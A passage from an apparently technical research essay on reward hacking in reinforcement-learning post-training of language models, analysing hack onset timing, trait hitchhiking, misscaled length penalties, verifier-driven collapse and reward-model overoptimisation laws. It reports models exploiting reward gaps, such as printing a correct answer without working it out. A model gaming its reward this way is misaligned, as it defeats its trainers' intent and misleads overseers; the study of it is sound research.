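| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | at 1 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | at 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

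The hack spread fastest when the visible score gave the model nothing to learn, because it was either out of reach or already perfect, and slowest when the score could improve gradually. The same planted flaw therefore had an onset at step 38 in one run and step 77 in another.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. The study gives one figure per condition, with no spread across seeds. In a separate experiment, a run that seems to have used the same set-up as the condition that averages over all checks took 64 steps to reach one half, rather than 58. With that much noise, a four-step gap, such as the one between 47 and 51, means little, but the gap between 38 and 77 is probably real.

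Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition between the visible task and the hidden word. Each rollout provides only a little information about what scored well, and when most of it concerns the visible task, little is left for the hidden word. This explanation is incomplete under the company's default advantage, because subtracting the group average doesn't reduce the bonus's average effect on the update, however much the visible scores vary. Competition could still arise in the optimiser, because Adam scales down a parameter's updates when the visible task produces large gradients for it. Dividing by the standard deviation would have a similar effect, because the standard deviation increases when the visible scores vary more.

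In one run, Prime Intellect told the model to avoid the letter "v", which rules out the hack's word, "silver", but the hack took hold more readily than before. In the two-behaviour model, breaking a visible rule should slow the hack. If using the word lowers the visible score by c points, the hack's lead is D = w − (1 − w)c, which disappears once c is large enough. But many ordinary words contain a "v", so texts without "silver" often broke the rule too, and c was probably small. The new rule also limited how far the visible score could rise, leaving the bonus as the main thing to learn.

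Instructions in the prompt also moved the onset. The hack passed one half at step 64 with no extra instruction, at step 51 when the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, and at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a three-billion-parameter model, the prohibition again led to the earliest onset (step 53, compared with 66 with no instruction), while the permissive prompt produced no hack within 100 steps. Mentioning metals may have brought the onset forward by making "silver" more likely from the start. Prime Intellect proposes a mechanism of this kind as a hypothesis.

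The study also looked for a signal in the variance of the hidden score within groups. Prime Intellect had defined takeoff as the point where the share of outputs containing the word passed one half for good. In every run where the hack took hold, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34 and 58 percent of outputs contained the word. This timing follows largely from arithmetic, because a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The peak confirms that amplification is strongest in the middle of the climb, but it gives no early warning and would look the same for any yes-or-no hack.

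### Traits that accompany rewarded behaviour

The hack described so far spreads because it earns more reward, but a behaviour can also spread without earning any, if it tends to occur in outputs that score well for other reasons. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) analyse this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 as a tool for evolutionary biology. Mann explains in *The Price Equation Since Price* that biologists mostly use it to describe how selection and other factors change the average value of a trait in a population.

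In reinforcement learning, the population consists of all possible outputs, each counted according to its probability. A trait is anything that can be measured in an output, such as its length or whether it overwrites the tests. Let s be an output's trait score, T the average of s over the policy, and ω the factor by which one update multiplies the output's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

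The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when outputs with a high trait score become more probable. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the trait scores themselves. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as its length or whether it contains a particular trick, because the same text gets the same score at every step.

Suppose 40 percent of a policy's answers are correct, and one update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.15 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. The model praises its own work in three quarters of the correct answers and one third of the wrong ones, so self-praise appears in half of all answers. The update raises that share from 0.5 to 0.3 × 1.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.525, even though the reward depends only on correctness. If self-praise had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, its share would not have changed.

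For a yes-or-no trait with share p, the selection term is p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in average ω between outputs with the trait and outputs without it. The two-behaviour model is the special case in which the hack's extra reward produces this difference. The selection term is zero when p is zero, so a trait that no outputs have stays absent unless something other than selection introduces it.

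Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct between 10 and 90 percent of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how far incorrect suggestions pulled the model's answers on 512 separate questions. Over 100 updates and three seeds per condition, the sum of the selection terms nearly matched the change measured directly.

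The agreement confirms that the terms can be estimated from samples, but it is not a forecast, because computing ω requires the policy after the update as well as before it. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that the Price equation is an identity, and that the current covariance alone cannot predict a trait more than one step ahead. Forecasting an onset requires further assumptions about how the covariance will change, such as those behind the amplification formulas.

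The hidden-word runs seem to show hitchhiking. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from fairy-tale scenes towards adventure stories, where a weekday fits more easily. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such side effects. "Iron" was not rewarded, but an engineer who saw only its growing share might take it for the hack. The same process could move the onset of a real hack. If an unrewarded habit becomes common because it accompanies good solutions, and the hack depends on that habit, the hack's base rate rises before any rollout has been rewarded for hacking.

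Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause. The toy model in *Physics of RL* deals with one such trait, reasoning about how to get reward. In that model, more diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of such reasoning, so that it still dominates in the end.

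### What this means for premise 1

In these formulas, a flaw affects the onset only by determining which outputs get excess reward and how much, which fixes p₀ and D. Different kinds of flaw can therefore lead to the same timing. Under plain policy gradient, misscaled weights that give an excess 0.1 points to a behaviour found in 1 percent of outputs take about as long to produce a majority of hacks as a blind spot that gives an excess full point to a behaviour found in 0.1 percent of outputs. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation and nothing else separates the scores, the size of the excess cancels out, and the flaw affects the timing only through the base rate p₀.

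An engineer who knows the onset and the training recipe can at best estimate a combination of base rate and extra reward. That estimate also depends on the reward available from doing the task honestly, as the onsets at steps 38 and 77 show. Premise 1 could still hold in practice if different kinds of flaw usually had different base rates. Misscaled rewards are the most promising case, because the policy may already produce the over-rewarded outputs and not need to discover them.

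## Immediate collapse and misscaled rewards

Over-rewarded behaviour spreads sooner if it is already common. In the two-behaviour model, with advantages divided by the standard deviation, a behaviour found in 30 percent of outputs reaches half of outputs about 36 times as fast as one found in 0.1 percent. A quantity such as length doesn't have to spread first. Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so a length term with the wrong weight starts to shift the average at the first update.

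This is the best argument for tying immediate collapse to misscaled rewards, but the damage may still come much later.

### A reversed sign

The most extreme weighting error is a reversed sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one in a project that trained a language model to continue texts in ways that people rated highly. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Together, the errors pushed the model towards the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model "quickly learned" to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after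 the run had finished.

The case fits the expected pattern, since every rollout was scored backwards from the first update. But the paper gives no training curve, so "quickly" could mean any number of steps within the run. Explicit text was also probably rare at first after innocent openings. If so, the policy had to sample it before training could make it more common, even though training pushed in the wrong direction from the start.

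### Only relative weights matter

GRPO ignores one kind of scaling error completely. If an engineer multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant k, the group mean and the standard deviation both grow by the same factor, and k cancels:

(k × reward − k × mean) / (k × standard deviation) = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Multiplying the coding reward by 10 turns 3.5 and 0.5 points into 35 and 5, but the advantages in the worked example stay at +1.73 and −0.58. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the advantages unchanged. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the sign of every advantage. In versions of the algorithm that don't divide by the standard deviation, a larger multiplier acts like a higher learning rate, although the Adam optimiser cancels much of that effect.

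Relative weights matter only in groups where the misweighted term varies. Swapping the coding weights, so that compiling earns 3 points and passing the tests earns 0.5, has no effect on the worked example because all eight programs compile. The swap would matter if two programs passed, four compiled but failed the tests, and two didn't compile.

| Programs | Correct reward | Advantage | Swapped reward | Advantage |
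|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that pass | 3.5 | +1.71 | 3.5 | +0.81 |
| 4 that compile but fail | 0.5 | −0.45 | 3.0 | +0.45 |
| 2 that do not compile | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | −1.71 |

The swap makes training reinforce failing programs from the first step. Its effect fades once nearly every program compiles, because the compile term is then the same across the group and the advantages depend on the test results. An engineer might see a slow start but no collapse.

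A length term doesn't fade in this way because length keeps varying. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. Without a length term, each correct answer has an advantage of +1. A length penalty lowers the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The longest correct answer is now below the group average of 0.255, so its advantage falls to about −0.2 and the update makes it less likely.

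Even so, published comparisons of length weights mostly show gradual effects. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the heaviest penalty made answers much shorter and left the model only slightly better than before training. As the penalty was relaxed, length grew smoothly, and performance improved and then levelled off. Yu, Feng and colleagues tried four length weights between 0.05 and 0.20 in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), and accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 77.2 and 78.0 percent. Somewhat misscaled weights can produce a mediocre model without any onset of reward hacking that could be timed.

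*ExpThink* (2026) comes closer to the expected pattern. It trained models to reason briefly and varied the reward for a wrong answer between 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0, the outputs became nearly trivial and quickly lost their variety, which did not happen at the other three settings. *ExpThink* attributes this collapse to the lack of any penalty for short wrong answers. But many rewards for mathematics give wrong answers zero without causing a collapse, so the zero probably did harm only when combined with the pressure to be brief.

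### A length term that failed late

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct test of how a weighting error affects timing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Their reward gives a point for correct formatting and otherwise depends on correctness and length:

- right answer: 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L)
- wrong answer: −β × (1 − ℓ/L)

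Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. Only β changed, while the bonus for short correct answers stayed at 0.3. The table shows accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer on the MATH-500 benchmark, with an asterisk where the paper first marks a collapse.

| Step | β = 0, run A | β = 0, run B | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 | 88.8 / 5,553 |
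| 200 | 86.2 / 5,142 | 87.8 / 4,753 | 89.2 / 4,666 | 88.0 / 4,793 | 88.2 / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6* / 1,634 | 76.0* / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8* / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8 / 2,571 | 55.8 / 984 | 62.4 / 881 | 56.0 / 594 | 67.8* / 1,392 |
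| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

None of these collapses was immediate. At step 400, the four runs that later collapsed had shortened their answers by 30 to 50 percent, but their accuracy was still within 2 points of its starting value. An engineer who expected weighting errors to show up at once would have cleared all four. Accuracy held at first because the model had been writing far more than it needed, and it fell clearly only when the average answer dropped below roughly 2,000 tokens. The onset therefore depended on how much unneeded reasoning the model started with and how fast the length terms removed it.

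The run with the smallest positive weight collapsed first, at about step 600, and the run with the largest collapsed last, at about step 1,000, although a larger weight was expected to bring collapse sooner. Lee and colleagues attribute the irregular timing to fluctuations early in training.

The experiment has only one run for each positive weight and two for zero. If the order of the three positive-weight runs were random, they would still come out in this sequence one time in six. The two runs without a penalty differ by at least 600 steps, more than any two runs with a penalty, even though they shared the same reward. The five runs also don't establish that a positive β causes collapse. If four of the five would have collapsed regardless of β, the survivor would still have been one of the two zero-penalty runs 40 percent of the time.

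Lee and colleagues have broader evidence from other reward designs. By their count, all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the methods also differ in other ways. One of the collapsed methods, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, according to the paper's own list of formulas.

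The printed formula for β also conflicts with the paper's explanation of the collapse. The formula gives a wrong answer −β if it contains no reasoning and 0 if it uses the full 8,192 tokens, so it penalises short wrong answers, whereas the explanation assumes a penalty that grows with length. If the code follows the printed formula, a larger β should have discouraged shortening and delayed the collapse. The table is consistent with that, since the runs with a larger β also had longer answers at steps 200, 400 and 600. If the code follows the explanation, the order of the collapses is probably due to chance.

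Every method in the paper's formula list that collapsed favours short correct answers, regardless of how it treats wrong ones. The run rewarded only for accuracy and format did not collapse, and at step 1,000 it still had 88.8 percent accuracy, with answers averaging 4,091 tokens. The brevity bonus is therefore at least as plausible a cause of the collapse as the term the experiment varied.

### How a small weight can dominate

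Lee and colleagues' mechanism depends on groups in which every answer is wrong. The differences in score then come entirely from the length term. With a penalty of β × ℓ/L, four wrong answers with 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 0.01 or 0.10, because β cancels. The printed formula reverses the signs, but β still cancels. All four advantages are zero only when β = 0.

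In a mixed group, the effect of β keeps its intended size. If 70 percent of the answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5. A difference of 4,000 tokens between two wrong answers changes their relative advantage by about 0.01 when β is 0.01 and about 0.1 when β is 0.10. The same difference between two right answers changes it by about 0.3 because of the brevity bonus.

The effect of the small weight therefore depends on how often every answer in a group is wrong. On a problem the model solves 20 percent of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in 2.8 percent of groups, and at a success rate of 70 percent this almost never happens. All-wrong groups can make up a noticeable part of training only if the data includes many problems the model almost never solves.

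Groups with only right answers are probably more common in this experiment, and in those groups the brevity bonus is the only signal. If the model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, all 16 answers are right in 18.5 percent of groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *DLER* that such groups made up nearly 40 percent of a batch in the middle and later stages of training a larger model. In these groups, a bonus of 0.03 would have the same effect as one of 0.3. This could explain why run B collapsed even though it had no length term on wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also attribute that collapse to excessive shortening of right answers.

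But they also argue that the advantages in uniform groups become infinitely large. Their Proposition 1 considers two wrong answers of different lengths. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so each reward is half the difference away from it. The standard deviation is also half the difference, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1, however close the two lengths are.

The proposition includes this value of 1, but also the claim that the advantage diverges as the lengths converge. The proof of divergence keeps the difference between the answers fixed while the standard deviation shrinks to zero. This is impossible with two answers, because the difference and the standard deviation shrink together. Advantages are also bounded in larger groups. With 16 answers, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.87.

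The corrected argument still describes a real problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can give a trivial difference in length as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator, which suppresses only the very smallest differences. The division therefore pushes the model steadily in a direction that hardly affects the reward. This fits the table better than explosive updates do, because accuracy took several hundred steps to fall in the collapsing runs.

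The same runs give further evidence against explosive updates. In collapsing runs, the share of groups whose samples all received the same reward rose above one half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 0.35. Just before the collapse, then, most groups had zero advantages and contributed nothing to the policy update.

Changing how advantages are normalised can improve results without changing the reward. Liu and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer over a length limit and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. When they divided by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, accuracy on a competition benchmark kept falling. When they divided by the whole batch's standard deviation instead, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 percent higher, with answers of similar length. They attribute the difference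 to noisy estimates within groups, since cutting answers off makes scores vary more. An engineer who saw only the falling curve might have changed the length penalty, even though it was the same in both runs.

### Shorter answers without a length term

Shrinking answers can indicate a badly weighted length penalty, but they can also occur without one. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) traces one cause to the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a short answer counts for more than one in a long answer. This favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones, so a model that is usually right drifts towards shorter answers. The effect is small in GRPO because the two tendencies roughly balance. It is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates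 for whole answers at once, where right answers come to dominate the update.

Yu and colleagues observed a more extreme case with plain GRPO. They trained a model to answer questions about audio recordings, rewarding only accuracy and format. After a brief plateau, the length of its reasoning fell almost to zero, which by itself would have suggested that training had failed. Yet the model's score on the MMAU benchmark rose from 65.2 percent before training to 75.2 percent after. The model apparently needed little written reasoning to improve on these multiple-choice questions.

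### Reward hacking and failed optimisation

A collapse in quality is reward hacking only if the proxy reward rises or at least holds steady. If the proxy reward falls too, the policy isn't exploiting it, and training has simply failed. When the policy is exploiting the reward, an engineer can read its outputs to see what the reward overvalues. When training has failed, the cause may instead be the learning rate or the normalisation.

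Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Before training, 88.8 percent of answers on MATH-500 were right, so the average reward, excluding the formatting point that every well-formed answer receives, was at least 0.87 even without any brevity bonus. By step 1,200, the four collapsed runs had between 59.6 and 66.2 percent right. Even if every right answer had earned the full bonus, their average reward on the same basis could not have exceeded 0.662 × 1.3 = 0.86.

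Calculated on the test problems, the proxy ended lower than it began in all four runs. This looks like failed optimisation, although the reward on the training problems could have behaved differently. Before the collapse, the proxy had risen for a legitimate reason, as answers became shorter at nearly the same accuracy.

GRPO is meant to raise reward, but it can lower it this far because it compares answers only within a group. Training can keep reinforcing brevity on easy problems, where every answer is right, even while brevity lowers reward on hard ones.

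The sign-flip bug probably belongs on the other side of the distinction. The computed reward presumably rose as the text got worse, though the paper doesn't show this.

A reward with no weights to misscale can also cause a late collapse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one mathematics problem at a time, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On some very hard problems, the training reward became high while accuracy on other problems dropped sharply. In one example, the model printed the right number for a geometry problem without working it out. The harm often appeared only after many updates. The reward ignored the reasoning, which left a gap the model could exploit.

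Every training log includes the proxy, so this check takes almost no extra work. It is more informative when the log also records each reward term separately. In Lee and colleagues' runs, such a log would probably have shown the brevity bonus still rising after the correctness score had begun to fall.

### A collapse within 50 steps

The fastest collapse with published step numbers came from a run with a poor evaluator. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark. Each question comes with a list of criteria that have positive or negative weights. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights. They compared 12 verifiers to test whether cheap ones are good enough for training, and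 several were.

In one run with LFM2 24B as the verifier, Qwen3 1.7B's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The table shows scores on the hard questions, averaged over three stronger reference judges.

| Model trained | Before training | With LFM2 24B | With Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
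| Qwen3 8B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Both verifiers used the same criteria and weights, so wrong weights alone cannot explain the collapse. On a sample of hard questions, the LFM2 verifier agreed with the reference judges on 52 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.01 with theirs. Its rewards therefore contained almost no information about quality. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly with the same verifier.

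A lack of information doesn't explain why the responses became short. LFM2 may have scored near-empty responses at least as high as full ones, which would be an evaluator blind spot and a case of reward hacking. Alternatively, noisy rewards may have let the policy drift until it broke down, with no effective KL penalty to hold it near its starting point, which would be failed optimisation.

Plesner and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. They also don't report how LFM2's own scores changed during the run, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Asking LFM2 to grade saved responses from step 9 and step 49 would be a direct test.

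Measuring the verifier's overall agreement with better judges would not have reliably predicted the poor training result. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B both scored 0.76 against the reference judges on F1, a common measure of agreement. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Qwen3 8B as the verifier scored 0.08, half its score before training, while the same model trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.34. The training logs show poor or collapsed runs, and the cause is again unknown.

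The step numbers need some caution, because the study used 960 rollouts per update and had no controlled repeats with different seeds. Still, an engineer who took a collapse within 50 steps as proof of a weighting error would have adjusted the criteria weights, even though changing the verifier was enough to avoid the collapse.

On legal and financial questions, Plesner and colleagues saw responses grow instead, from an average of roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. This happened with every verifier they used on these questions, including LFM2 on the financial ones. They could not tell whether the extra text was useful detail or padding that earned more points.

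## Gradual drift and exploitable gaps

Answers that grow longer during training, as in the legal and financial runs, suggest why a gap in the reward might do its damage slowly. A very short answer often leaves out something useful, so at first, rewarding length improves the answers. Once an answer is complete, further length mostly adds repetition, but it still raises the score if the reward has no term for relevance or brevity. The reward gradually becomes a worse proxy for quality as the policy moves away from answers in which length and quality went together.

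Partial credit creates a similar exploitable gap on tasks with correct answers. Verma recommends partial credit because a binary reward often gives every rollout in a group the same score, and therefore zero advantage. But a graded score can stay level while accuracy falls, as it did for Verma's search agent. Verma's rule is that each increase in score should require getting closer to a correct answer.

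### A curve with a predictable peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the best evidence, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that the time of onset varies predictably with how rough the proxy is. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair always counted as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a language model against each proxy with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

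Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain from a grows in proportion to d, while the loss from b grows slightly faster and eventually overtakes it. At the peak the slope is zero:

a − b ln d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

Two illustrative cases with a = 1 show how sensitive the peak is to b.

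| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 106 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 786 | 148 |

Raising b by a third cuts the KL at the peak to less than a fifth of its previous value. The formula can't hold at the very start of training, where it gives an infinite slope, but it fitted the rest of the curves well and extrapolated to larger KL.

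In reinforcement learning, as the proxy reward model grew, a stayed nearly constant and b fell smoothly. Small and large proxies therefore gave similar early gains, but further optimization stopped helping sooner with the small ones. More training data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

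They connect a and b with different kinds of error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. With equal variances that is half a point. The ratio is always positive, so noise of this kind slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues read the shortfall in a as this loss. A reversal needs the relation between proxy and gold to change as outputs become unlike those in the proxy's training data, and they expect such failures to account for most of b. Their example is answer length, and they compare the failure to a proxy that ignores relevant features, which is close to an exploitable gap.

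The formula also implies that fresh data should postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues considered retraining the proxy k times at equal intervals of d, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. The gold score is then d(a − b ln d + b ln k), which peaks at k times the original d. They did not test this projection.

### How far a given amount of data reaches

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived the missing relation with data. If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and let the policy diverge from its starting point by K nats, the gain in true reward scales roughly as √min(log M, K). The precise upper limit is

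gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

The proof treats training as selecting among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random responses, so its gain is at most σ√(2K). The gain is also limited by the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any others. Even a perfect choice among these 2pM responses gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), and the lower of the two limits applies.

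Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once. This uses all M comparisons and yields a full ranking, from which the policy takes the best suitable response. The data term in this construction is ln(p√(2M)) because the ranking covers only about √(2M) responses.

Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the KL budget that a policy can use productively. In the construction, it adds half that, about 1.15 nats. If the usable budget was 8 nats, a tenfold increase in data raises it to at most 10.3 nats, and the achievable gain grows by only 13 percent.

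Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either by choosing the response with the highest proxy score among N candidates or by shifting probability towards high-scoring responses. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of optimisation.

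With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M), but √(log M) predicted significantly better with the two larger proxies. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so breadth varied along with quantity.

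Two weaknesses limit the law's use in the argument from timing. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, but an engineer would need its position. Their construction also makes the proxy the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so the true reward levels off when the data run out and never falls. The law locates the point after which more optimisation is useless, but the harm that Gao and colleagues measured must come from errors that the theory leaves out.

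Even so, this is the strongest case for inferring a flaw from timing. With everything else fixed, an early peak indicates that the reward model is too small or was trained on too little data. But the timing here only distinguishes degrees of one kind of flaw, so this case doesn't support premise 1.

### From KL divergence to training steps

Only the gold score peaked. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, with no bend where the gold score began to fall, so an engineer who logs only the training reward cannot tell when the decline started.

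Even those who measure the true reward have to convert KL into steps. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. In the two cases above, the run with b = 0.4 would then peak after 43 percent as many steps as the run with b = 0.3. A training recipe that increases d twice as fast would halve the number of steps to the peak, and so would raising b from 0.30 to 0.38. The step number alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward model is worse or the recipe is faster.

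Policy size has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and both peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so it would have reached its peak later, although the reward was identical.

The peak is also flat. Under the formula, the gold score at x times d* is x(1 − ln x) times its maximum for every curve, so it is 95 percent of the maximum at half the peak's KL and 92 percent at twice the peak's KL. For a run that peaks at step 240, this range extends from about step 170 to step 340, and errors of a few percent in the gold score could make the peak appear almost anywhere in it. If the 13 percent increase in usable distance from ten times as much data carried over to reinforcement learning, it would move the peak by only about 30 steps.

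It probably wouldn't carry over exactly. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same gain, because each update starts from an already altered policy and some of the changes have nothing to do with reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

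KL logs can be misleading even within one method. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, its correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If the log averages over tokens, this seemingly small value corresponds to a KL of about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, which is enough for a substantial change in behaviour.

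### Heavy-tailed errors

In theory, some reward errors allow extreme hacking at almost no KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as true reward plus error and ask how often very large errors occur. The probability that the error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential if its distribution is heavy-tailed, and at least exponentially fast if it is light-tailed.

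Suppose a policy produces outputs with a proxy score above t in a fraction 1/t of its rollouts. This adds at least about 1 point to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The minimum KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were at the start:

| Score threshold t | Share of rollouts | KL if the starting probability is 1/t³ | KL if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
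| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to raise the average proxy score approaches zero as the outputs become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy, the true reward of these policies can be no better than before training. In that case, a limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent reward hacking, and tracking KL divergence wouldn't reveal when it began.

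The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. At t = 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example, the starting policy produces a suitable output once in a billion rollouts, and even the main *DeepSeek-R1* run drew only about 5.3 million. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as test results or rubric scores, can't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also found that two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They searched one of them for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence they found in 1 percent of outputs would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

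Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward peak and then decline. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and quality depend on each other, so that the outputs a reward model overrates most tend to be worse in other respects.

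### Drift caused by the evaluator

Dependence of this kind doesn't require a gap. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to every answer within one standard deviation of the average. The reward omits nothing, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Selecting answers by score still gives a rise and a fall:

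| Keep only answers scoring above | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Most answers with very high scores are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (At extreme thresholds the average climbs slowly back towards 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0.)

The formula for the curve isn't specific to one cause either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on pairs of better and worse summaries, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The same formula described the results, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Runs with a loose KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the data.

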